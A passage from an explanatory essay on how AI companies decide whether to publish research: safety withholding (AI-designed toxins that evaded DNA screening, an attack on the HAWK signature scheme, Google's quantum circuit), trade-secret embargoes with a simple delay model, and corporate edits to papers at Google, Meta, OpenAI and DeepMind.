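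The paper suggested restricting the tools as well as the details. It proposed vetting people before giving them models, data or code that they could easily misuse, and offering drug-design programs through an online service that limits what users can request. Such a service works only for software whose owner still controls it.

### Proteins that passed DNA screening

Microsoft dealt with a similar problem at much greater length. Companies that sell custom DNA screen orders to prevent people from buying the genetic code for a dangerous protein. In 2023, while preparing for a workshop, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, his colleague Bruce Wittmann and the biochemist David Baker used AI to design altered versions of a known toxin. They tested the designs on four DNA companies' screening systems, and nearly all the designs got through, as The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon*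 (2025) reports.

At a workshop, a biosecurity official from the US National Security Council told the authors that they probably did not want to distribute their draft paper, and they took the advice. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, by Horvitz, recounts that the team worked confidentially with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers for ten months to find weaknesses in biosecurity screening and develop patches. The team borrowed this approach from computer security, and did not go public until the patches were widely in use. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reported that the patches greatly improved detection of the altered proteins most likely to still work. No one made any of the proteins, so it is unknown how many would have been toxic.

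With the screening software patched, the team still had to decide what to publish. It spent weeks consulting government agencies and biosecurity experts. Some experts wanted full openness so that researchers could reproduce and build on the work, while others wanted to withhold more.

The first version submitted to *Science* deliberately left out details, and the journal rejected it because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Horvitz was not surprised, since he was trying to stop bad actors from reproducing it.

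The solution was to publish the paper in *Science* in October 2025 and put the sensitive data and code under the control of IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit. Researchers who want access must give their identity, institution and intended use, and an expert committee reviews each request. The material is divided into tiers by how hazardous it is. Successful applicants sign agreements that include a duty of confidentiality. The arrangement also provides for releasing material once the danger has passed, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft paid for an endowment to keep it running permanently.

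This arrangement is better than simply leaving the data out because other scientists can check the result, and Microsoft does not decide which ones. A company that keeps the data itself could turn away a critic or a competitor and call it a safety decision. Microsoft says no leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard before.

The restrictions offer limited protection because the study used open-source design software, so a capable attacker could try to repeat it without applying for access. They mainly deny that attacker a shortcut. They also cost money. A company the size of Microsoft can endow a nonprofit for one paper, but few university groups could. Researchers without an institution may also find it hard to satisfy the committee.

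The case also complicates the claim that the company is the last gatekeeper. A government official persuaded Horvitz's team not to circulate the first draft, and a journal rejected the vague version. Neither could have stopped Microsoft from posting the paper on its own website, but they had influence because the team wanted their advice and a publication in *Science*.

### An attack on an unused signature scheme

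Software flaws and screening gaps can be patched, but a flaw in the mathematics of a cipher may be fixable only by replacing the cipher.

HAWK was a proposed digital signature scheme, a method for proving that a message comes from its stated sender. Its designers had entered it in a US government competition for schemes that would withstand future quantum computers. In 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model working with one researcher, found a much faster attack in about 60 hours (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). The attack reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers had intended.

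Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June. On July 28 it notified the competition's public mailing list and published a full paper with demonstration code. It withheld nothing from the final paper, which seems clearly right. Nobody was using HAWK to protect anything, so there were no users to attack. The competition exists to find such flaws before a scheme becomes a standard, and judges need to see an attack to assess it. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is still choosing its new ones.

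The designers withdrew HAWK from the competition. One of them, Léo Ducas, said that it could still be used securely but would no longer be efficient enough to compete, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). Daan van Gent, a cryptographer who had been working towards an attack himself, believed that only one modest step had been missing. A human reached similar results later the same week. Knowing that an attack existed may have helped that person, but either way Anthropic probably could not have kept the attack secret for long.

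The few weeks' notice was a small burden for Anthropic and gave the designers a chance to check the attack before it became public. It is weak evidence of what the company would do with an attack on a code that banks and browsers rely on. Anthropic raised that question but did not answer it, saying only that governments, academics and industry would all need to help.

### A secret that lasted two months

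Google had already faced a version of this question. Craig Gidney, one of its quantum computing researchers, had found a way to cut the computing resources a future quantum computer would need to attack elliptic curve cryptography to about a tenth. Cryptocurrencies and many other systems depend on it. No existing quantum computer could carry out the attack, but replacing the vulnerable systems will take years.

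Gidney had published similar improvements before. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), he writes that this time there was pushback on whether publishing was wise. The concern was that if powerful quantum computers arrived soon, some companies would not have switched to new cryptography in time, and the details might help attackers more than defenders.

As a compromise, Google published the size of the quantum circuit needed for the attack in March 2026, along with a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to prove you have something without revealing it. Other researchers could verify that Google had a circuit of the stated size, but not see how it worked. Babbush and Neven, who lead research and engineering in Google's quantum group, said they had discussed the release with the US government, and urged other teams to do the same. On paper this was an excellent solution, because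 people planning their defences need to know how soon to replace their systems, and for that they need the circuit's size but not its design.

About two months later André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, published circuits that needed similar resources to Google's, and slightly fewer for one part. Schrottenloher had worked from Google's earlier papers. One of them, on a different problem, described a technique for multiplying numbers on a quantum computer, and multiplication was also the step of the attack that needed the most resources. Gidney had expected something like this. To keep the new result secret, Google would also have had to withhold the earlier paper, before anyone knew it was sensitive.

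He now thinks that Google should simply have published. Announcing a solution while keeping it secret attracts people to the problem, and in a field as small as quantum computing, that can multiply the number working on it. Knowing that a solution exists also makes it easier to find. And if a team proves that only it knows how to carry out a valuable attack, criminals learn whom to threaten.

Ivezic (2026), in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, reports that in April the security firm Trail of Bits found bugs in Google's proof software and used them to forge a proof for a circuit that used impossibly few resources. Google fixed the software and its result stood. Still, readers could not check the method themselves, as they can with an ordinary paper, and had to trust the code that checked it.

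The early reproduction probably did no harm, since no machine could run the circuits. But it is good evidence on whether a company can stop knowledge from spreading, which is the second half of the gatekeeper claim. GPT-2 was publicly replicated in about six months, and the circuits in two months. In both cases the company had announced its result, had published related research, and withheld something that others could rebuild without the company's private equipment. If the companies had announced nothing, the knowledge might have stayed private for longer, but nobody could have prepared for it.

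### Research that makes AI more capable

The reviewer's questions work best when a paper could help with a particular kind of harm, such as code-breaking or poison design, so they work badly for the half-price training method. That method makes every future language model cheaper to build, including harmful ones, and the reviewer can't just cut the dangerous details because the method is the whole paper.

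Some people would withhold capabilities research (work that makes AI systems more capable, as opposed to safer or better understood) because they think faster progress leaves less time to learn how to control those systems. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would "reduce our traditional publishing in the future" while making it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards. When it withheld GPT-2, OpenAI said that the innovations behind such models were so central to the field that controlling research on them would slow AI progress as a whole.

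The two kinds of research sometimes overlap. Anthropic's HAWK paper advertised its model's abilities and also helped defenders remove a weak scheme. A better method for making models follow instructions helps developers control the models, and it also makes them easier to sell.

A more serious objection is that a selfish competitor would choose the same policy. A company that keeps the half-price method secret can train its next model at half the cost while its rivals pay full price, so the policy slows their progress but not its own. Having fewer companies at the frontier might still be safer, but a company that makes this argument always has an interest in it, because it is one of those few.

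Outsiders have to infer the reviewers' motives from how the company acts when caution goes against its interests. A company that withholds a method because it thinks the method is dangerous would also be reluctant to use it in its own products. It would also keep publishing safety research that helps its rivals.

The length of a delay is another clue to whether its purpose is safety or commercial advantage. Microsoft waited until DNA companies had installed the patches, which made publication less dangerous. Google DeepMind's reported embargo on strategic papers lasts six months. A cheaper training method is no safer to publish after six months unless someone has used the time to build a defence, but by then it has often lost its value as a secret.

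## Review for trade secrets and competitive advantage

A reviewer checking for trade secrets has to judge what the company would lose if its competitors read the paper. Competitors can learn something from almost any paper, so a company that considered only this loss would publish almost nothing. AI companies have published thousands of papers, many on methods that rivals could copy, and they had commercial reasons to do so.

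### What a company gains from publishing

Letting scientists publish helps a company hire, because many will accept lower pay in return. The economist Scott Stern tested this in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) by comparing job offers that the same biologists received from different employers. Employers that let scientists publish tended to offer less money. Comparing pay between different people could hide this discount, because the best scientists often get both more freedom and more pay. Stern also pointed out that openness can raise wages, because a firm whose scientists take part in open research may hear about useful discoveries sooner and may share some of the extra profit with them.

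Scientists differ a lot in how much they care about publishing. In *The Price of Silence*, Roach and Sauermann (2011) asked 1,400 junior life scientists how much extra pay they would want from an employer that restricted publication, and some wanted none. Those who saw papers mainly as a way to get their next job wanted less than those who wanted to advance knowledge. More capable and better-trained scientists wanted more, so a company that bans publishing must pay the largest premium to the people it most wants to hire.

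Both studies looked at life scientists, who earn far less than top AI researchers. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) compares AI researchers' salaries to those of professional athletes and adds that shares can make early employees billionaires. A company paying that much can probably get researchers to leave much of their work unpublished.

Modern Descartes' *Why did Google Brain exist?* (2023), an essay by a researcher whom Google had just laid off, gives other reasons for a company to publish its research. Google Brain, one of the company's two main AI labs at the time, often published more at top conferences than entire universities. One reason was prestige, which also helped to recruit engineers who would never write a paper. The author had not considered applying to Apple, because it had no presence in machine learning research. Another reason was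 that researchers could quit and take their knowledge with them anyway, so publishing gave away less than it seemed to.

For some time, Google also linked researchers' promotions to outside recognition of their work, apparently because its committees of senior researchers found it hard to tell which results were significant. A company that publishes gets outsiders' judgment of its research free, along with corrections from people who try its methods and find that they fail.

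Finally, a company can benefit when others build on its work. The essay argues that Google published important papers on language processing in 2014 and 2017 because it wanted the whole field to advance. Few other companies could offer the resulting products to a billion people. Meta had a similar reason to share its Llama models. In *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a Meta employee says the company promotes the models for use on other firms' devices, from augmented reality glasses to medical equipment.

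### What rivals gain

*Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021), a study of companies in general, found that they produced more research when they used it themselves and less when rivals used it. The study linked about 800,000 corporate publications from 1980 to 2015 to the patents that cited them. It treated citations in a company's own patents as evidence that the company was using its research, and citations in rivals' patents as evidence that the research had helped them.

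An earlier draft, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), explains this with a simple model of two competing firms. One firm does research, which makes innovation cheaper for both. It keeps adding research until

saving on its own innovation = cost of the research + profit lost to the rival

The better a rival is at learning from a company's research, the less research is worth doing for the company. Xerox's Palo Alto lab, for example, made discoveries in the 1970s that helped Apple and Microsoft, and Xerox failed to commercialise many of them. The lab still paid for itself for a while because Xerox used its work on the laser printer.

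The draft does not claim that use by rivals caused companies to cut their research. The result is also hard to apply to publication review because the study measured research by counting papers, so a company that did research but didn't publish it would look the same as one that did none. But a reviewer with a finished paper faces much the same choice as the firm in the model, except that the company has already paid for the research. The reviewer should approve the paper if the benefits of publishing exceed the expected loss from rivals using the research.

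A company can expect to lose more by publishing when it faces more competition. The former Brain researcher distinguishes between peacetime, when a company publishes if it gains more than the research costs, and wartime, when it also has to consider how much its competitors gain. OpenAI's alliance with Microsoft meant that a second company could bring language models to a billion people. The researcher thought this had almost certainly ended Google's policy of publishing to help the whole field.

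Trade secret law gives reviewers another reason for caution. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), information is a trade secret only if it is not generally known, is valuable because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable precautions to keep it secret. Publication ends the secret permanently, so a company can't undo a careless approval. Review can count as one of these precautions, which gives a company some reason to run one even if it rejects very few papers. In practice, companies often simply assert that information is a trade secret when it may not qualify, and a reviewer inside the company has even less need to prove that it does.

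Patents are a poor substitute for secrecy here. A company has to describe an invention publicly to patent it, and it would struggle to find out whether a rival had used the half-price training method inside the rival's data centre.

### What an embargo buys

A company can embargo a finished paper, delaying publication for a fixed period rather than withholding it permanently. How much this helps depends on how soon a rival would have found the result anyway.

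Suppose that one rival is searching for the half-price method and has the same chance of finding it in every month, at a rate of λ per month. After t months, the chance that it still hasn't found the method is e^(−λt). The rival gets the method when it finds it or when the embargo ends after d months, whichever comes first. Adding up the chances from the start to month d gives the average delay:

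average delay = (1 − e^(−λd)) / λ

If the rival would take six months on average, λ is 1/6, and a six-month embargo delays the rival by about 3.8 months. These numbers are illustrative, and the formula assumes that nothing leaks and that the rival can use the method as soon as the paper appears.

| Embargo | Average delay to the rival | Chance that the rival finds the method first |
|---|---|---|
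| 3 months | 2.4 months | 39% |
| 6 months | 3.8 months | 63% |
| 12 months | 5.2 months | 86% |
| Permanent | 6 months | 100% |

The first months of an embargo add the most delay. A six-month embargo gives the company almost two thirds of the delay that permanent secrecy would, and the company can still publish afterward. The last column should concern the researchers, since a rival that finds the method first might also publish it first.

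The company can work out when to end the embargo by comparing the value of another month of secrecy with the cost of waiting. Suppose it loses $5 million in business for each month in which the rival also trains at half price, and waiting costs it $2 million a month in lost credit and frustrated staff. At the start, another month of secrecy is worth the full $5 million. After six months it is worth only $1.8 million on average, because the rival probably has the method already. The company should therefore publish after five or six months.

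This calculation depends on the company not knowing what its rival has found. If it knew after six months that the rival was still searching, secrecy would be worth as much as on the first day, and if it knew that the rival had succeeded, secrecy would be worth nothing. A fixed embargo is a sensible rule for a company that doesn't know how far its competitors' research has progressed.

A secret lasts less time when more rivals are searching for it. If four rivals search independently and each would need six months on average, the first will succeed after about a month and a half on average. If that rival publishes, the six-month embargo has protected the secret for only that long, but if it also keeps quiet, the other three learn nothing. Each company's secrets therefore last longer when its competitors are secretive too, which may be one reason the top firms tightened their rules at about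 the same time.

A paper sometimes gives rivals much less than the formula assumes. Google published descriptions of several of its large-scale computing systems, such as MapReduce, and competitors still needed five to ten years to get workable alternatives, according to the former Brain researcher. The engineering was the difficult part, so a training trick that takes ten lines of code would spread far faster.

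### Google puts products first

In February 2023, about two months after ChatGPT appeared, Jeff Dean told Google's researchers that the company would share papers only after turning the work into products, according to a Washington Post report that May. In April, Google merged Brain with DeepMind, its other AI lab. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain* (Alba and Love, 2023) describes the merger as an attempt to avoid falling behind.

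Requiring a result to appear in a product before it is published differs from an embargo because the wait has no fixed end. A result that goes into a product within weeks can be published soon, but one that never becomes a product might stay secret indefinitely, even though it is worth less to competitors. The rule has some commercial logic, since a launch shows rivals that something works and gives them a reason to look for it.

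DeepMind's six-month embargo, which the Financial Times reported in April 2025, is more formal. ITdaily's summary of the story, *Gemini Above All*, says DeepMind also refused to publish some papers at all, especially if they contained sensitive information about Google's Gemini models. One researcher called a ban on publishing a career killer, and some said they left directly because of the rules. DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research, but acknowledged that its policy had changed.

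Some of the reported refusals did not involve trade secrets. A comparison that makes Gemini look bad doesn't show a competitor how to build anything. DeepMind also blocked some papers on weaknesses in other companies' models to avoid seeming hostile. A reviewer who applied only the rule about losses to rivals would have approved most of these papers.

Google's critics and defenders both bring up *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), in which eight Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Márquez recounts in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* that a DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use ..." OpenAI built its GPT models on the Transformer, but Google also used it, in the BERT model that it added to its search engine in 2019, and benefited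 from years of improvements by outsiders. Google would also have had trouble keeping the secret, because all eight researchers eventually left the company. Publishing was probably a smaller mistake than it looks in hindsight, though an embargo of a year or so might have been worth a great deal to a company that was quicker to turn research into products.

Publication counts are consistent with the reports of stricter rules but do not prove them. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found some evidence that leading companies and universities published fewer papers on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep drop at DeepMind. They mention competition as a possible reason, but also note that DeepMind had taken on a major product. Researchers working on Gemini may have written fewer papers, which would lower the count even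 if review had not become stricter.

Industry's retreat from conferences also began before ChatGPT. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that the share of papers with an industry author at five AI conferences peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has fallen since. Industry papers now document their methods better than before. One explanation the study offers is that companies now publish mainly work that no longer gives them a competitive edge, so they have less reason to withhold the code and data.

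Google and DeepMind publish far more research on generative AI than their main competitors. Strauss and colleagues credited them with 969 papers between January 2020 and March 2025, after adjusting for co-authors at other institutions, compared with 64 for OpenAI and 62 for Anthropic.

Google has since reorganised the lab. In August 2026, Demis Hassabis moved from chief executive of DeepMind to chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations, reporting directly to Google's chief executive. Engineers interviewed for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) said that the lab was losing some of its independence. A Google spokesperson said that the lab would keep its research autonomy. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) reports that in September the two launched an institute where their own and outside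 researchers can work on big questions about AI.

There is no sign that Google has dropped the embargo, but it still announces scientific work. When the 2025 rules came out, the head of the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing a project like AlphaFold, its protein-structure software, as readily under them. In September 2026, Google DeepMind announced a new weather model and a map of the predicted effects of every possible single-letter change in human DNA. This roughly fits the economic rule, because a weather model brings DeepMind prestige and does little to help OpenAI make a better chatbot.

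### Meta's research lab

Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR) had a reputation for openness. It developed PyTorch, a programming framework that much of the field uses, and Meta let outsiders download its Llama models. In 2025 Meta began requiring an additional internal review before FAIR could release its work, according to six people cited in The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*. Some employees thought this limited their scientific freedom. LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, considered stepping down that September, partly because Meta had appointed another chief scientist for its new superintelligence labs.

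heise online's *FAIR* adds that Meta wanted the lab to spend more time on products and less on publishing, because other companies could benefit from its papers. A Meta spokesperson denied blocking anyone: "we have not prevented researchers from publishing." This does not contradict the rest of the report. Additional readers can delay a paper or wear down its authors without ever refusing it.

Meta makes most of its money from advertising, so giving away a language model used to cost it little revenue and hurt competitors who wanted to sell theirs. Its incentives changed once it had spent heavily on a team to build the best model in the world, because a paper that helped those competitors then did Meta more harm. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs across its AI division, including some at FAIR. It avoided a fight over individual papers, but in November LeCun, the best-known defender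 of open research on its staff, announced that he was leaving to start his own company.

### GPT-4 and AlphaFold 3

A company can have both commercial and safety reasons for withholding technical details. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report described the model's test results at length but gave no details of the model's size, design, hardware, training data, training method or the amount of computing used. OpenAI explained the omissions in a single sentence that cited both competition and safety.

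Different groups could have used the missing details. Only an organisation with an enormous computing cluster could have trained a copy of GPT-4, so the training method would mostly have helped other large AI companies. That is a clear commercial reason for secrecy, and it can also be a safety reason if one believes that a faster race between these companies is dangerous. Keeping the method secret would do little to stop an ordinary criminal, though. Information about the training data might have interested copyright lawyers more than AI companies or criminals.

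Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge at the time that competition was the more pressing reason and that safety would become more important later. His unusually frank statement makes safety look like a secondary reason in this case. But OpenAI also published a long account of the risks it had found in GPT-4, which a company that only wanted to protect its position could have left out.

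AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, appeared in *Nature* in May 2024 without its code. Scientists could use it through a website, which limited them to a small number of predictions a day and banned commercial use. Hundreds signed a letter protesting that they could not properly check or build on the result. DeepMind soon promised to release the code for academic use within six months, and did so in November.

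DeepMind again had both safety and commercial motives. A tool for designing molecules can raise concerns about biological weapons. Isomorphic Labs, a drug company with the same parent as DeepMind, had also helped develop the model and was using it to look for medicines. The terms of the November release help separate these motives. DeepMind gave the trained model only to academics who applied for it, which could serve either purpose. But it also kept the ban on commercial use, which would not deter a terrorist and mainly stops drug companies that compete with Isomorphic.

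The protesters could not force DeepMind to release anything, and *Nature* had already accepted the paper. But they seem to have got a firm release date by threatening the company's standing among scientists, which it cared about. By November, Baidu, ByteDance and the start-up Chai Discovery had built similar models from the paper's description, so DeepMind had less to gain by keeping the code secret.

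### How long secrets last

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI said that it had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and that o1 did better the longer it was allowed to think. OpenAI did not publish the details of its training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek explained its training method in a paper and let anyone download the model.

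That was about four months after the preview. The secret had lasted longer, since OpenAI must have had the method for some time before it had a product to show. The announcement may have shortened the time the method stayed secret, since anyone who read it knew that the approach worked and roughly where to look.

Mark Chen, a senior researcher at OpenAI, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. His statement is better evidence than test results because he knew OpenAI's method and could read about DeepSeek's, but it covers only some of the ideas. OpenAI also said it had signs that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models, which would have been a cheaper way to catch up.

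Publishing most of a method can prompt others to try to work out the rest. An employee of the Chinese company Ant Group said in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* that DeepSeek had not released R1's datasets or training software, and that this was a major reason to try to reproduce R1 openly.

Secrets also spread when people change jobs. Nolan reports that in one week of June 2026, Noam Shazeer, a leader of the Gemini project and one of the Transformer's inventors, left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left Google for Anthropic. Two more AlphaFold veterans joined Anthropic. Departing researchers must leave their code behind, but they remember which experiments failed, and a new employer can save months by not repeating them.

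Publication review does not protect trade secrets from theft. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that companies probably neglect the security of their algorithmic secrets even more than the security of their finished models. If a company waits six months to publish a method that halves its costs, it gains no lead over anyone who has already copied the method from a poorly protected server.

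The gap between open and closed models gives a rough idea of how quickly competitors catch up. On benchmark scores, the best models with downloadable weights have at times trailed the best closed ones by only about three months. Because this gap is based only on scores, it doesn't show how long competitors take to learn the methods behind them, or therefore how long secrets last.

A developer can match another model's score by using more computing power, better data, a different method or that model's output. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate some of these causes by studying 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. For the best models, greater computing power explained 80% to 90% of performance. Among smaller models, some developers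 needed up to 61 times as much computing power as others for the same result.

Their estimates show how hard it would be to detect the half-price method from outside. In their data, ten times as much computing multiplied a model's odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. Halving the price of computing is like doubling the amount, which would multiply the odds by only about 1.27 and raise a score of 70% to about 75%. A rival without the method could get the same five points by spending twice as much. The difference would also be easy to miss because efficiency varied widely even among models from the same company. After adjusting for computing power and release date, the study found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used computing 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th.

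The large differences between developers suggest that some know-how stays inside companies for years, even though many employees change jobs. However, the study could not observe secrets directly. Its measure of a company's advantage includes good engineering, good data, and help from larger "teacher" models, whose training costs it does not count. The study also relied on outside estimates for some closed models and left out reasoning models like o1.

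*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that developers with less money could catch up much more slowly if frontier companies kept their improvements to themselves. In its model, they still catch up eventually, as long as the whole field continues to share some progress. A company can therefore lose its lead in benchmark scores within months and still hold a valuable secret about how to reach those scores cheaply. When a rival's new model does as well as the company's own, publication reviewers can't tell whether the rival has found the method in an embargoed paper or bought more chips.

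## Review for reputation and legal risk

A paper that would help neither a rival nor a criminal can still cause trouble for the company that publishes it. Suppose the team behind the half-price training method wants to mention training on thousands of copyrighted books. Publishers could sue, reporters would probably write about it, and a regulator might ask questions. The company can avoid this by asking the authors to change a few sentences instead of blocking the paper.

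Outsiders rarely see what reviewers change, because only the final text is published. The main exception is Google, whose employees told reporters in 2020 and 2021 what reviewers had done to three papers.

### Google's list of sensitive topics

Google began its sensitive-topics review in June 2020, three employees told Reuters. Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing certain subjects. This consultation came much earlier than the ordinary review, which starts with a draft. A researcher who learns at the outset that a project will require months of meetings may choose a different one, even if nobody has blocked the first.

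Google's list of sensitive topics had dozens of entries. It included technologies such as face analysis, sentiment analysis (software that detects emotion or opinion), systems that sort people by race, gender or political affiliation, and systems that recommend web content. It also covered oil, insurance, telecoms, home security, self-driving vehicles, China, Iran, Israel, religion, location data and COVID-19. Any study of bias in Google's own services also counted as sensitive.

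No single concern explains the whole list. Software that sorts people by race or politics can harm them whoever builds it, and a project involving Iran might raise sanctions issues. But Google also sells home security cameras, its parent company owns the self-driving firm Waymo, and YouTube depends on recommendations. For those subjects, Google's commercial interest is at least as good an explanation as concern for the public. The list covered subjects regardless of a study's results, so in theory a study favorable to YouTube would have received the same scrutiny as a critical one.

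Google told its staff that "seemingly inoffensive projects" were increasingly raising "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". An ethical problem usually means harm to someone outside the company, while a reputational one means harm to Google. If the same people review a paper for both, they can easily treat embarrassment to the company as an ethical problem.

It is hard to say how often Google interfered with its researchers' papers. Jeff Dean said that they had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. Reuters found three papers whose authors had received requests not to cast Google's technology in a negative light, but it could count only cases that someone reported to it. Reuters could not establish whether Timnit Gebru's paper had gone through the sensitive-topics review. Four staff researchers, including Margaret Mitchell, believed that Google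 was starting to interfere with crucial studies of possible harms. Mitchell said that blocking qualified researchers for reasons unrelated to good peer review would amount to censorship.

### A positive tone for recommendation systems

In the summer of 2020, a senior Google manager reviewed a paper on recommendation systems shortly before publication. The manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they did not have to hide from the real challenges. One of the researchers later told the reviewers that the authors had removed all references to Google products.

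Reuters compared a draft with the published paper. In the draft, the authors mentioned YouTube and raised concerns that recommendation systems could promote disinformation, unfair results and too little diversity of content, and lead to political polarisation. In the published version, they wrote that the systems could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content.

Both statements can be true, since the draft described what recommendation systems might do to people and the published version described what a well-designed one could achieve. But the published statement is much less useful as a warning. A later version, *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021), describes previous arguments for promoting accuracy, fairness and diversity and for reducing addiction and polarisation. Readers have to infer for themselves that someone thinks existing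 systems fall short on all of these.

The 2021 version is still quite critical of the industry. Stray and colleagues complain that companies fix problems one at a time, often after they have become widespread, and that designers tend to notice the problems that affect people like themselves. They associate the most troubling side effects with endless feeds and autoplay, both of which YouTube uses.

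The main text never mentions YouTube. The case studies cover Facebook at some length, along with Twitter, Spotify, Yahoo and others, but Google appears only through its Jigsaw unit's tool for detecting abusive comments. This is a strange gap in a survey of how large companies have modified their recommendation systems, and readers could conclude that Facebook had more to fix than YouTube did.

The published paper that Reuters examined also gave no credit to Google researchers, and the reporters could not determine why. The 2021 version partly explains the omission. It lists two authors, Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon, whose names were missing from earlier versions, according to a footnote, "by determination of their employer". The footnote doesn't name the employer, but it was probably Google. Leaving out the names denied the two researchers credit for their work and kept readers from seeing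 that some of the authors worked for a company with a large stake in the subject.

### Lawyers edit a privacy paper

The best-documented edits concern *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020), which showed that an attacker can get a model to repeat passages from its training data word for word. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-2 generate 600,000 samples and looked for ones it had probably memorised. One method compared how well GPT-2 could predict a sample with how much an ordinary file-compression program could shrink it. If text is hard to compress but very easy for the model to predict, the model has probably seen it before.

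The researchers picked 1,800 GPT-2 samples that seemed likely to be memorised, searched for them online and asked OpenAI to check them against the training data. They found that 604 were memorised, including some that contained the contact details of private individuals. By prompting GPT-2 further, they also recovered 1,450 lines of somebody's source code.

GPT-2 was not a Google product, but the attack would work on any language model. The larger versions of GPT-2 also memorised much more than the smaller ones, and Google was building large models too. "Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" pointed out that Gmail's autocomplete was trained on users' private messages, so extracting unique passages from it would break confidentiality.

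A draft paper described how leaks from a model could infringe copyright or violate European privacy law, according to a person who spoke to Reuters. The authors removed the discussion of those legal risks after company reviews. In February 2021 one of them, Nicholas Carlini of Google, emailed hundreds of colleagues about what he called "deeply insidious" edits by company lawyers. BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* reports that the lawyers required the authors to change "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". The lawyers also had them delete references to Google technology, the finding that the model leaked copyrighted content, and the words "breach" and "sensitive".

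Carlini objected that the lawyers were changing the researchers' own judgment of their results. If academics call something worrying and a Google lawyer makes them put it more nicely, he wrote, "this is very much Big Brother stepping in". Readers would take the milder wording for the researchers' honest opinion. Google denied that the lawyers were trying to control the tone. It said it had no problem with the topic and had edited the paper thoroughly because some legal terms were used inaccurately.

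The version posted in December 2020 doesn't quite fit either account. Carlini and colleagues still write "Worryingly" about the growth of models, mention the "dangers of memorization", repeatedly call data "sensitive" and name Gmail. Perhaps the lawyers objected only to particular sentences, or the researchers won some of the arguments. The main text doesn't argue that the leaks break copyright or European privacy law. So the legal claims disappeared while much of the alarmed tone remained, which supports Google's explanation more than one might expect from Carlini's email. But that explanation can't account for everything on his list, since neither "concerns" nor the name of a Google product is a legal term.

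Much of the evidence on copyright also remained, so a copyright lawyer would hardly need the missing paragraph. The authors report that GPT-2 almost never reproduced the authorship notice or terms of use along with the code it had memorised. They also argue against the prevailing view, which they quote, that a model copies at most a trivial amount of any one work.

### Google Translate's mistakes

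Reuters did not name the third paper but described it as a December 2020 paper about AI for understanding a foreign language. A source said the authors had softened a reference to Google Translate's mistakes at the request of company reviewers.

This was probably *ParsiNLU* (Khashabi, Cohan and colleagues, 2020), which introduced tests of how well language models understand Persian. It came out that month, three of its authors worked at Google, and it contains the phrase about fixing inaccurate translations that Reuters quoted. Iran was on Google's list of sensitive topics, which might have drawn extra attention to the paper, though that is a guess.

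The authors translated existing English test questions into Persian with Google Translate, then had Persian speakers correct the results. About 66% of the translations in each of two sets needed some correction. Some corrections may have been minor, so these figures are not an error rate, but they are more embarrassing than most adjectives would have been. The published paper gives them close to the sentences that name Google Translate, so if the reviewers wanted to hide how often the product made mistakes, they failed.

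Khashabi and colleagues added a note that their views were their own and not those of the companies they worked for. A disclaimer like this is an easier alternative to rewriting a paper. It signals to readers that a criticism is not company policy, although it would do little to keep the criticism out of a lawsuit.

### What a lawyer can improve

Machine learning researchers can easily get the law wrong. Whether copying a text infringes copyright may depend on how much someone copied, for what purpose, and whether an exception applies. The experiment with GPT-2 could show that a model had reproduced some code, but not that anyone had broken the law.

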